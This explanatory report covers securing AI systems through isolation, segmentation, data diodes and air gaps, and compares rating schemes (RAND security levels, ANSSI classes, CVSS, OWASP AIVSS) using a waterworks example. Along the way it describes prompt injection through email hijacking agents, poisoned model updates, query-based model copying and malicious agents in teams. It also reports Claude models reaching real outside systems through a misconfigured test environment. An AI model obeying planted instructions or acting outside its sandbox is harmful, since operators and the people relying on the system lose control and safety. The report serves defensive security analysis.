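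The damage faulty agents do also depends on how the team is organized. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), researchers made some agents introduce errors into their work. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, where one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. The team recovered up to 96.4% of the errors when agents could challenge each other's work and an extra agent inspected the messages.

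Dividing the work can also stop some deliberate attacks. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) reports that two known attacks succeeded between 37% and 77% of the time against single agents but never against any of three multi-agent systems. The paper then proposes an attack designed around how such systems pass messages, so the earlier failures show only that attacks designed for a single agent may fail against a multi-agent system.

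*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that teams of seven language model agents kept their consensus on school mathematics problems with up to six malicious members. A classical theorem guarantees agreement among nodes only if fewer than a third of them are malicious, which means at most two out of seven. The result is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem covers every possible way a node could misbehave and the experiment covered only particular kinds of misbehaviour. The problems also had answers that an honest agent could check without trusting the majority, whereas an agent can't work out by itself whether a supplier's bank details have really changed.

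Cross-checking works best when the same attack can't compromise the checker. If the waterworks' head office adds a second agent that runs the same model and reads the same email, the planted instructions may hijack both. They can't hijack an ordinary program that rejects any order to a supplier not on an approved list, because that program doesn't interpret the email. Similarly, each of the forty plants could compare a new shared model with the old one on a wide range of readings, including some from storms, and reject the new one if the doses differ too much.

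## How much exposure does isolation remove?

Operators can isolate an AI system by degrees, from requiring a login to cutting every network link. The stricter measures stop most attacks that need a live exchange with the system. They help much less against harmful data, software and people that the operator lets in.

### Logins and query limits

A login keeps out strangers who find a server by scanning the internet, but not someone with a stolen password or a paying customer who copies the model through an ordinary account. It also doesn't stop an attacker who plants instructions in an email, because the assistant that reads the email is already logged in.

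Programs also log in, often with a key that never expires. In guidance from July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises operators to give every AI system its own identity and, where possible, short-lived credentials. If a key expires after an hour, a thief has at most an hour to use it.

A per-account query limit slows attacks that need thousands of answers, until the attacker opens more accounts. It also caps the load one account can create in an energy-latency attack, but it doesn't stop a prompt injection that works the first time.

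### Segmentation

The waterworks could put its controller in a separate zone, behind a firewall that lets only a data server exchange messages with it. An infected office computer then couldn't reach the controller directly. The attacker would first have to take over the data server or an account that can use it. If the data server also delivers model updates, a doctored update would still get through.

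*Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions* (Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how much segmentation limits the spread of an attack in healthcare. It compares a segmented and a connected design for a network of 100 nodes, such as medical devices and clinical software, divided into five groups. In both designs, the chance of a link from one node to another in the same group was 6%. Between groups, it was 0.6% in the segmented design and 2.5% in the connected one. If the groups are equal in size, both designs have about 114 links within groups, but the segmented one has about 48 between groups and the connected one about 200.

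Each run starts with attackers trying to compromise every node from outside:

chance of initial compromise = (0.08 + 0.20v + 0.10a) × (1 + 0.80A) × (1 − 0.75P)

Here v is the node's vulnerability, a its accessibility, A the attackers' AI capability and P the strength of prevention, all from 0 to 1. With v and a at 0.5, no AI and no prevention, the chance is 23%. The attack then has three rounds to spread along the links. With mid-range values throughout, each link has about a 20% chance per round of passing it on, before adjustments for AI, containment and segmentation.

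At the end, the model adds up the compromised nodes, weighted by their criticality k and their privileges q:

cyber exposure = sum of k × (0.5 + 0.5q) over all compromised nodes

This "exposure" index therefore measures how much the attackers have taken over, not how easily they could get in. Averaged over 100 runs, it was 14.462 in the segmented design and 22.603 in the connected one, an increase of 56.3%. The average number of compromised nodes rose from 35.52 to 55.59. Each compromised node contributed about 0.41 to the index in both designs, so the index adds little to the plain count.

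These numbers come from probabilities that Patel and colleagues chose themselves and didn't calibrate to real hospitals, not from observed attacks. If the probabilities had been closer together than 0.6% and 2.5%, the effect would have been smaller. The published confidence intervals cover only variation between runs, not the chance that the model is wrong. When the researchers repeated the comparison on 20 randomly generated networks, the average increase was 46%.

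The direction of the result is also nearly inevitable, because a link in this model can only spread an attack and can't deliver a security fix or alert anyone to a break-in. Still, the simulation illustrates that segmentation does not prevent the initial compromises. More than a third of the nodes were compromised even in the segmented design. In a separate experiment, prevention and containment together reduced the number of compromised nodes from 79.72 to 31.97, while prevention alone reduced it to 53.64 and containment alone to 59.88.

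Patel and colleagues calculated clinical impact separately from exposure. When they raised the dependence of clinical procedures on the technology from 0.2 to 1.0, the impact index rose from 1.021 to 7.567, while exposure stayed at 25.526 because its formula doesn't include dependency. A real hospital could also face much greater harm from the same number of compromised devices if its procedures depended more on the technology.

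### Limiting what leaves

An attacker who has broken in often wants to send something out, such as stolen documents or the model itself. If the waterworks' email agent can connect only to approved addresses, it can't send the network plans to an unknown server. But data can sometimes leave through an approved service, as the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot showed.

A cap on the amount of outgoing data doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting the most advanced models from hostile states, propose enforcing such a cap in hardware around the machines that hold a model's parameters. The shortest time in which an intruder can copy the model over the network is then

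time = size of the model / permitted data rate

A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so copying it over a link capped at a million bits per second takes about 93 days. The same link could carry about 3.6 million answers of 3,000 characters each per day, enough to keep the model useful. That is also more than the peak of Alibaba's campaign to imitate Claude, which reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. A cap that protects the parameters can therefore still allow large-scale imitation.

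The cap also works only if the model is much larger than the output it needs to send, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. If the waterworks' dosing model took up 100 kilobytes, sending it out over the same link would take less than a second.

The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about protecting AI models and found heated disagreement about limiting output rates. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. They may have had different kinds of work in mind. Answering questions takes little bandwidth, but researchers who move large files between sites would quickly reach the limit.

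### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway, or data diode, is hardware that can carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If the waterworks sends out its readings and doses through a data diode, head office can watch the plant, but nobody there can send the controller a query, a command or a doctored file over that link.

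An attacker at head office could still copy the simple alarm model if its inputs and probabilities both came out through the gateway. The gateway also doesn't check files a technician carries in.

By contrast, a gateway that only lets data in prevents data theft over the link but admits poisoned data and malicious updates. A service that answers questions needs traffic both ways, and two gateways facing in opposite directions restore the exchange of queries and answers that query attacks depend on, though the operator can inspect each direction separately.

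For AI in industrial plants, CISA and its partner agencies recommend pushing data out to the AI system without giving it lasting access to the plant. They also recommend one-way transfers and a monitored holding area for data going to the business network. Pushing data over an ordinary connection protects less than a data diode does, because replies travel back along the same link.

In the healthcare simulation, adding 35 one-way links raised exposure only from 16.610 to 17.332, while a two-way version raised it to 24.916. However, the two-way network had 396 links instead of 202, apparently because nearly every link was made two-way, not just the 35 new ones. The comparison therefore greatly overstates how much keeping the new links one-way reduces exposure.

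### Air gaps

An air gap stops remote attackers from querying the model or sending it commands, and it stops stolen data from leaving over a network. It doesn't stop dishonest employees or attacks that don't need a network connection, such as infected USB sticks, backdoors planted before delivery and objects that fool a camera.

Thiergart and colleagues plan for an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft therefore adds many other measures to the air gap. It bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from secure areas and requires two people to authorise critical operations on the models. It also requires shielding, because electronic equipment gives off signals that can reveal what it is processing.

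Training data are harder to keep out, because the model needs them. Under the draft, staff hold all outside data in a separate area until software and human reviewers have checked them. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available checks are inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

Their air-gapped network can also span several cities. It has no connection to outside networks, but its sites are joined by links that are each encrypted by two devices from different suppliers. An attacker could still reach the cables between the sites. The researchers list the links' ability to withstand a hostile state as an open question.

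### RAND's security levels and what followed

SL5 (Security Level 5) is the highest level on the scale RAND published in 2024 for protecting a model's weights, which are its trained parameters. RAND defined each level by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of its measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than one proof of identity |
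| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Separate networks for staff and guests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A limit on queries from the same credentials |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A hardware limit on the output rate |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

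The levels differ in more than isolation. Many of the measures concern staff, suppliers and buildings, and RAND warned that extra investment against one type of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another.

RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. It exempted models in production from complete isolation, because customers normally had to reach them online, and called for more research on protecting those models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses part of that problem with a design that uses strict partitioning and one-way gateways to protect trained models while they answer queries. RAND believes that builders could implement the design today with proven technology, though it still needs detailed engineering and prototypes. Its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it suitable mainly for national security, emergency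 response and pilot projects.

Thiergart and colleagues also cover training and research. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029. Current best practice at leading AI companies falls short of that level, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) examines threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations. A NIST workshop agenda for the same month (NIST, 2026) also lists a RAND standard for SL3.

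*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues) extends the levels to the research ideas behind AI models. An engineer can carry an idea out of the building in their head, so a cap on outgoing data offers little protection. At the top levels, companies might have to restrict their employees' travel, remote work and communication.

### What isolation costs

An isolated system gets security fixes late. If a technician visits a waterworks once a month, he or she installs new fixes about two weeks after their release on average. The delay is less dangerous than on a public server, but a malicious file on the technician's USB stick could exploit an unpatched flaw.

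Isolation also makes monitoring harder. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that cloud security services may be unavailable to devices with intermittent connections. Such devices need to detect trouble themselves and store their logs until they can send them. At the air-gapped waterworks, the logs stay on site until the technician visits, so head office might take a month to discover that a doctored model had been adding slightly too much chlorine. An outward one-way gateway would avoid most of this delay without letting commands in, so it is arguably a better choice than an air gap for this plant.

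Staff also have to move data by hand. The draft SL5 standard would require them to use encrypted physical media whenever a transfer between the most secure zones exceeds the data cap. This could make training one model across several sites infeasible, although Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some training might work with one exchange a day. The forty waterworks could easily manage a monthly exchange by courier, but every delivery could bring in a malicious file.

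An air-gapped operator also loses access to cloud models and to any built-in AI that needs the internet, so it can use only models that run on its own machines. The Canadian Centre recommends small local models for sensitive data where feasible, but the operator then has to pay for the hardware, energy and upkeep. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues that air-gapped AI is a strategic necessity, citing concerns about the security, privacy and control of data in cloud models. That argument is more convincing for military plans than for routine office work. Isolation is also more practical for the waterworks' dosing model, which needs nothing from the cloud, than for an email agent, which can't do its job without a network.

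Disconnecting a system in an emergency carries different risks. Patel and colleagues warn that isolating a medical device during treatment can interrupt monitoring or care. In *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners tell operators to establish an isolation plan. CISA also wants plants to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. At the waterworks, operators could switch to a preset chlorine dose they have already tested.

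### Isolation that exists only on paper

According to ANSSI, industrial networks often connect to office networks and sometimes directly to the internet, yet many operators mistakenly believe that theirs are isolated and therefore safe. The agency expects growing demand for plant data to make real air gaps a "utopian concept".

An isolated system can become connected without anyone deciding to connect it. The Canadian Centre says many devices come with cloud services switched on, and CISA warns that customers of a secretive supplier may not know about functions that make outside connections. If the waterworks installed a pump with a built-in mobile modem, the plant would be connected even though its network diagram still showed an air gap.

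In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the test environments, which were supposed to be simulated, to the internet.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists incorrect configuration and extra copies of sensitive data in less secure places among the ways to bypass a security system altogether. An air gap around the controller won't protect the dosing model if an engineer keeps a copy on a laptop that goes online.

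Wrongly believing that a system is air-gapped can be worse than knowing it is connected, because the operator may not bother with logins, timely fixes or monitoring. To find unknown links, the Canadian Centre recommends watching outgoing traffic for unexpected destinations. The draft SL5 standard also calls for regular tests of whether data can get out. Neither check is enough if it covers only known connections. For example, traffic from a pump's mobile modem would bypass the company network, so someone also has to inspect the pump.

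## How do security assessments turn connectivity into a rating?

After finding all of a system's links, an assessor still has to decide how much they affect its rating. A method can treat connection as a yes-or-no condition, as in the tiers US regulators once proposed for medical devices, or measure it on a scale. The clearest example of a scale is in the method ANSSI published in 2014, which it has since replaced with one that doesn't use exposure to determine a system's class. ANSSI wrote the 2014 method for industrial control systems, not AI, so the method would rate the waterworks' whole control system, of which the dosing model is only one part.

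### From links to a class

The method estimates impact and likelihood separately, then looks up the class in a table. The likelihood estimate starts with exposure, which combines the five levels of connectivity with three levels of functionality (how complex the system is).

| Functionality | Isolated (1) | Company network (2) | Wireless (3) | Private links or outside operation (4) | Public network (5) |
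| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: sensors, actuators, controllers and operator panels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2: the same, plus supervisory software and local databases | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3: anything more complex | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A permanently connected workstation for programming the controllers is enough to put a system at functionality level 3, because it gives an intruder powerful tools. On this scale, an isolated system with such a workstation is as exposed as a simple system with wireless sensors.

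The assessor then adjusts exposure for the expected attackers and the people who use the system:

L = E + ⌈(A + U − 2) / 2⌉

L is likelihood, E exposure, A the attacker level and U the user level. The half-brackets mean that the assessor rounds up to a whole number.

The attacker level runs from 1, for untargeted viruses, to 5, for states. ANSSI recommends at least 3, for a determined person with limited means, such as a dismissed employee. Industrial systems stay in service so long that at least one such person will probably want to attack them. The user level is 1 if everyone with access has had security training and the operator can trace everything they do. It is 2 if some actions are untraceable, 3 if there are no special requirements for authorised users, and 4 if unauthorised people can interfere with the system.

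For impact, the assessor takes the worst result from separate scales for harm to people, harm to the environment and loss of service. A permanent disability is level 3, a death level 4 and several deaths level 5. Impact and likelihood together give the class:

| Impact | Likelihoods that give class 1 | Likelihoods that give class 2 | Likelihoods that give class 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | All | None | None |
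| 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 and above | None |
| 3 | 1 only | 2 and above | None |
| 4 | None | 1 to 3 | 4 and above |
| 5 | None | 1 and 2 | 3 and above |

### The waterworks' class

Suppose a wrong chlorine dose could kill someone, so the impact is 4. The plant has only sensors, a pump, a controller and a panel, so its functionality is 1. The expected attacker is a determined individual (level 3), and the staff are trained and traceable (level 1). The formula adds (3 + 1 − 2) / 2 = 1 to the exposure. If the operator had no special requirements for its staff, their level would be 3 and the formula would add 2.

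| Connectivity | Impact 4, users 1 | Impact 4, users 3 | Impact 3, users 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated | L = 2, class 2 | L = 3, class 2 | L = 3, class 2 |
| Company network | L = 3, class 2 | L = 4, class 3 | L = 4, class 2 |
| Wireless | L = 4, class 3 | L = 5, class 3 | L = 5, class 2 |
| Private links or outside operation | L = 5, class 3 | L = 6, class 3 | L = 6, class 2 |
| Public network | L = 6, class 3 | L = 7, class 3 | L = 7, class 2 |

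With well-managed staff, the plant stays in class 2 when it joins the company network and moves to class 3 when it adds wireless sensors. With users at level 3, it moves to class 3 when it joins the company network. Because of the rounding, the same happens with users at level 2, so a single kind of action that nobody can trace could decide the class.

If the mechanical stop on the pump limits the worst outcome to a permanent disability, the plant is in class 2 whether it is isolated or on the internet (last column).

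On the five-level connectivity scale, only the steps from isolation to the company network and from there to wireless can change the class, and even these make no difference at impact 1 or 3. The attacker level is at least 3, so the formula always adds at least 1 to the exposure, and a likelihood of 1 never occurs. A wireless link gives an exposure of at least 3, and so a likelihood of at least 4. The class is the same for all likelihoods from 4 up, so a plant with one wireless sensor gets the same class as it would on the public internet.

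Two slips in ANSSI's examples leave the class unchanged, which shows how little the upper levels matter. In one, an appliance factory has functionality 3 and connectivity 3, which gives an exposure of 4 in the table, but the text uses 3. In the other, *Practical Case of a Road Tunnel* gives the tunnel's power supply a likelihood of 6 whether its connectivity is 4 or 5, although the formula gives 7 when connectivity is 5.

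ANSSI also worked through the example of a water supply system that served 500,000 people and whose sites communicated over telephone lines and mobile data. Its connectivity was 5 and its likelihood was 7. ANSSI considered only an interruption of several hours, which it rated as impact 3, so the system was in class 2, as it would have been even without any links.

The class still limits what a system may connect to. ANSSI requires a new assessment after every technical change, so if the impact-4 waterworks connected to the internet, it would be reassessed as class 3, and class 3 systems may not connect to a public network. At impact 3, the same plant could use the internet if it had a compelling operational need. ANSSI also bans remote maintenance of class 3 systems, unless operations make it unavoidable and the engineers work from another class 3 site.

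### Links that affect the class in other ways

In the road tunnel example, all nine functions have a likelihood of 6, so their classes differ only because of impact. Fire detection is in class 3 because a failure could kill several people, and video surveillance is in class 1 because it only supplements other functions.

The sensors that detect oversized vehicles were initially in class 1, but they send commands to the traffic signals, which are in class 2. ANSSI recommends that class 2 equipment not rely on information from a lower class, so it moved the sensors up to class 2. For class 3 equipment, this recommendation becomes a requirement.

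If the waterworks' controller were in class 3, its sensors would therefore have to be in class 3 too. The computer that trains the dosing model arguably would as well, because it supplies the model file the controller relies on. This rule fits AI better than the connectivity scale does, because it extends the controller's class to the systems where an attacker could poison the data.

A link inside a plant can also raise the impact of an attack rather than its likelihood. ANSSI put a chemical plant in class 2 partly because its safety system was completely separate from the production controls. If the two had been connected, an intruder in the production controls could have disabled the safety system too. That would have raised the impact to 4 and put the plant in class 3.

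### How CVSS scores a single flaw

ANSSI's method rates a whole system, whereas the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of a single flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security incident teams, maintains CVSS. One CVSS metric, the attack vector, describes how remote an attacker can be and still exploit the flaw.

For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, version 3.1 adds two parts and rounds the total up to one decimal place:

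score = impact + exploitability

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each word on the right stands for a number that the assessor looks up. In the worst case, the attacker gains total control, which makes confidentiality, integrity and availability 0.56 each. The attack is simple (0.77), needs no account (0.85) and needs no help from a user (0.85). This gives

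impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.873

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 4.573 × attack vector

| Attack vector | How the attacker reaches the flaw | Weight | Exploitability | Score | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Across one or more routers, possibly from anywhere on the internet | 0.85 | 3.887 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Adjacent | From the same local network, radio range or secured private network | 0.62 | 2.835 | 8.8 | High |
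| Local | At the keyboard, through a login session or through a file that a user opens | 0.55 | 2.515 | 8.4 | High |
| Physical | By touching the device | 0.2 | 0.915 | 6.8 | Medium |

FIRST gives the higher score because more people can attack a flaw over a network than can reach the machine in person. But the weights don't measure how many attackers there are or how often they succeed. FIRST and the consultancy Deloitte adjusted the formula until its results roughly matched the severity that experts had assigned to real flaws. With a tolerance of half a point, a flaw the experts consider "high" can still be scored "critical". Critics had questioned features of the equation that the specification doesn't justify, so Mell, Spring and colleagues examined how well it captures its maintainers' opinion in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*.

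"Network" also covers flaws that an attacker can exploit only from inside a company's intranet, so an AI server with no public address can have a flaw rated 9.8, just like one on the open internet. If the server is on a secured network that outsiders can't reach, the operator can change the attack vector to "adjacent", which lowers the score to 8.8. But published scores usually leave out such local adjustments. INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, stresses that CVSS measures severity, not risk, and that an assessor has to consider exposure and threat separately.

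ANSSI and CVSS rank some links in opposite orders. ANSSI rates wireless above a company network and a leased private network above both. In CVSS, a flaw that works across the company intranet scores 9.8, but one that works only within Wi-Fi range or on a secured private network scores 8.8. The orders differ because ANSSI adds up the ways into a system, so a wireless plant has the risks of the company network plus those of radio. CVSS rates a link only by how far away an attacker can be when exploiting one flaw.

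The categories have also changed. An older definition in *Attack Vector*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, treats physical access and a local user account as one category, while CVSS version 3.1 separates them and scores them 1.6 points apart.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaced the formula with a ranking. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 sets and asked experts to compare the sets. Each set's place in the resulting order determines its score, and smaller adjustments distinguish flaws within the same set.

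The attack vector still has the same four values, but the ranking combines it with privileges and user interaction. A flaw reaches the highest of three levels only if an attacker can exploit it over a network, without an account and without help from a user. The same flaw would be on the middle level if it required adjacent or local access. Flaws that require physical access are always on the lowest level, as CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1* also states.

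Version 4.0 adds a metric, attack requirements, for conditions that the attacker needs but that aren't security measures, such as a position on the path between two machines. It can therefore distinguish an attacker who has to get between the waterworks' sensors and its controller from one who can connect directly to the controller.

The new version also scores harm to the flawed system separately from harm to other systems, and it counts danger to people as harm to other systems. This suits the waterworks, where damage to the controller matters much less than harm to the people who drink the water.

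### Feasibility in vehicles

One method suggested in ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for road vehicle cybersecurity, uses the same four attack vectors to rate how feasible an attack is rather than to score a flaw. An attack over a network has high feasibility, an adjacent one medium, a local one low and a physical one very low. The assessor then combines feasibility with impact to determine the risk.

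This method is quick and works early in a car's design, when engineers know which connections the car will have but not which flaws. The standard also suggests a more detailed method that considers the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. Under that method, an attack could get a high feasibility rating even without a network connection.

### Where AI attacks don't fit

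A mail system accepts an email that contains a prompt injection like any other message, so the email doesn't exploit an open port on the assistant's server. An assessor could call this a network attack, because the attacker can be anywhere. But FIRST's "local" category includes tricking a user into opening a malicious document, which is fairly similar to sending an assistant a malicious email.

The choice matters. Suppose the injection lets the attacker read everything the assistant can read but change nothing. The impact is then 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, and version 3.1 gives three plausible scores:

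| How the assessor sees the email | Attack vector | User interaction | Score | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A message sent to an online service | Network | None | 7.5 | High |
| The same, but an employee has to ask the assistant a question | Network | Required | 6.5 | Medium |
| A malicious document that a user opens | Local | Required | 5.5 | Medium |

The highest of these scores matches the US vulnerability database's score for EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. The formula gives Microsoft's own score of 9.3 if the harm spreads to a second system and the attacker can also make minor changes. Calling EchoLeak a network attack seems right, since anyone who could send an email could try it.

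Altered objects fit even less well. Someone who sticks a note on a stop sign doesn't use a network, log in to the car or touch it, so none of the four attack vectors describes the attack. An assessor who settles for "physical" can rate the attack at most 6.8 under version 3.1, or 7.6 if the harm spreads to a second system. The vehicle standard's quick method would rate its feasibility as very low. Yet once someone has worked out which note fools the model, putting it up takes a minute, and it can affect every passing car that runs the same model. Clouding the water in front of the waterworks' sensor is a similar attack.

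CVSS 4.0 also doesn't account for the number of queries an attack needs, because its attack complexity metric deliberately excludes time and number of attempts. Copying the waterworks' alarm model with four queries could therefore get the same complexity rating as copying a face recognition model with 41,216 queries, although disconnection and query limits hinder the second attack far more.

ANSSI's method has different gaps. It considers only availability and integrity, so stealing the dosing model would count as having no impact unless the thief used the copy to plan an attack on the water. It also rates all wireless links alike. Replacing an unauthenticated cable with an encrypted radio link could move the waterworks from class 2 to class 3, even though the change would make readings harder to forge.

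The functionality scale also doesn't account for whether a controller runs a model that keeps learning. A model that never changes and one that retrains every month on live data can get the same level, although the second is easier to poison. However, if a training computer stays connected to the controller, an assessor could treat it as a programming workstation. That would raise the functionality to 3 and the likelihood to at least 4, so the impact-4 waterworks would be in class 3 even with an air gap.

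### Adapting CVSS to AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents. Version 0.8 came out in March, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). In mid-2026, Spektion, a security vendor, described AIVSS as early-stage and still at version 0.8.

AIVSS starts with a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

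uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The assessor rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1: the agent's autonomy, tools, use of natural language, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changes of identity, work with other agents and ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak protection and 0.67 for strong, tested protection.

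One of OWASP's examples is an AI agent that runs a city's water treatment. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds the agent false data, and the agent shuts off the water supply. The CVSS score is only 6.9, partly because the attacker has to be on the local network and needs high privileges. The factors add up to 7.5, so the uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 2.26, which raises the final score to 9.2 and the rating from medium to critical. Strong protection would lower the score to 6.1.

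The waterworks' dosing model is much simpler. It might get full marks for autonomy and opacity, and half marks for the one pump it controls and the few readings it uses. With a sum of 3 and the same CVSS score, its rating would be 7.8. The difference seems reasonable because an agent with more freedom can do more with false data.

None of the ten factors measures how outsiders reach the system, so connectivity counts mainly through the CVSS score, and the uplift reduces its influence. Under CVSS 4.0, a worst-case network flaw that affects only one system scores 9.3. With a factor sum of 7.5, the uplift would raise that to 9.8. The gap between this score and that of the flaw in the water treatment agent would shrink from 2.4 points to 0.6, and both flaws would be rated critical. That rating may suit an email agent, which strangers can reach by design, but it is harder to justify for an agent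 behind an air gap.

The uplift also pushes most flaws towards the top of the scale. Of OWASP's ten examples, CVSS rates three as critical, three as high, three as medium and one as low, while AIVSS rates seven as critical and three as high. High scores are expected because OWASP chose examples it considers core risks, but they give an operator little help in deciding what to fix first. The default settings contribute to the high scores by assuming that a working demonstration exists and that protection is weak. OWASP warns against reading much into small differences and is working on a decision tree to use alongside the scores.

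In the example with the largest uplift, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goals through conversation, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. Part of the rise makes up for a questionably low starting CVSS score. OWASP lowered that score by counting the attacker's own side of the conversation as user interaction, but FIRST's metric covers only people other than the attacker.

When the uplift is larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises restricting the agent rather than focusing on the technical flaw. For the waterworks' email agent, that could mean requiring a person to approve outgoing messages or limiting which files it can open. Both measures would reduce the harm from a prompt injection without changing how the agent is connected.

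## Should connectivity count towards the class at all?

In 2025, ANSSI took connectivity out of its classification by dropping likelihood, so impact alone now determines a system's class. Operators still estimate likelihood, but in a separate risk analysis that can't change the class.

Suppose again that a wrong chlorine dose at the waterworks could kill one person. That is level 3 of 4 on the new scale of human harm, so the plant is in class 3 regardless of its network connections.

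| Connectivity | 2014 class (trained, traceable staff) | 2025 class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated | 2 | 3 |
| Company network | 2 | 3 |
| Wireless | 3 | 3 |
| Private links or outside operation | 3 | 3 |
| Public network | 3 | 3 |

If the pump's mechanical stop limits the worst outcome to a permanent disability, the plant is in class 2 in every row under both methods.

### Why ANSSI dropped likelihood

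Under the 2014 method, protecting a system could lower its class, and with it the protection the system was supposed to have. The plant with wireless sensors, for example, is in class 3, and a wrong dose there could kill someone. If the operator replaces the sensors with cabled ones, that danger remains, but the likelihood falls from 4 to 3 and the plant moves to class 2. If the milder class 2 measures then lead the operator to stop training staff and tracing what they do, the likelihood returns to 4 and the plant to class 3.

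ANSSI calls this a feedback loop and gives it as one reason why too many systems ended up in class 3. The loop itself lowers classes, so the excess apparently came from a workaround. Assessors commonly held the likelihood constant to stop the class from moving, and a system whose likelihood stayed high stayed in class 3 however well the operator protected it.

*Enhancing Industrial Cybersecurity*, by the consultancy Wavestone, has a simpler explanation for the crowding, which is that the method had only three classes. The new scale supports this. Under the 2014 method, systems that could kill people were in class 2 or 3. They are now in class 3 if they could kill one person and class 4 if they could kill several, so dropping likelihood didn't move any of them down. The improvement comes from the extra class at the top, which has taken over some of the strictest rules. Neither ANSSI nor Wavestone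 says how many systems were in class 3, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem was.

ANSSI also objects that likelihood changes too fast. It depends on things like international tension and unpatched flaws, which can change within days, whereas industrial equipment stays in service for more than ten years and sometimes for 30 or 40. An operator can't rebuild a plant's network every time the threat changes. ANSSI instead wants operators to be able to tighten their checks within a few hours when the threat rises.

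This is a good reason to leave the current threat out of the class, but a weaker reason to leave out connectivity, because a plant may well keep the same links for years.

### How the class now limits the links

The class still determines which connections a system should have. ANSSI's *La cybersécurité des systèmes industriels* (2025), a companion guide of detailed measures, sets different rules for each class.

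| Link | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data from the plant to the office network | One-way, to an authorised destination | One-way, at least through a firewall | One-way, at least through a one-way gateway | One-way, for example through a data diode |
| Data from the office network to the plant | One-way, from an authorised source | The same, with a change of protocol and checks on both sides | As in class 2 | None |
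| Direct internet access | None | None | None | None |
| Remote maintenance | Connections on demand, for a limited time | Also needs more than one proof of identity | Also needs an intrusion detector | Discouraged |

These are recommendations, and an operator who can't follow one can record an exception and review it periodically. They are stricter on internet use than the 2014 rules, which allowed it in a class 2 plant with a compelling need, but looser on remote maintenance. Wavestone's *Industrial cybersecurity* notes that the earlier guide banned remote maintenance in class 3, whereas the new one advises against it only in class 4.

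At the class 3 waterworks, a new dosing model from head office would have to pass through a one-way path with checks at both ends. The checks might well catch ordinary malicious code, but they would probably miss a tampered-with model that contains no such code and adds too much chlorine after a storm.

### Schemes that rate impact or attackers

US federal agencies have left connectivity out for much longer. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, rates the potential impact of a security failure as low, moderate or high, separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Harm to people is high if it involves death or life-threatening injury. A system gets the highest rating of any information it holds. In one example, a power plant's control system is rated high for integrity because of its sensor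 data, even though its office records would be rated low.

The waterworks would also rate high for integrity, with or without a network. Unlike ANSSI's classes, the US categories include confidentiality, so the potential harm from theft of a valuable model or patient records could raise a system's rating.

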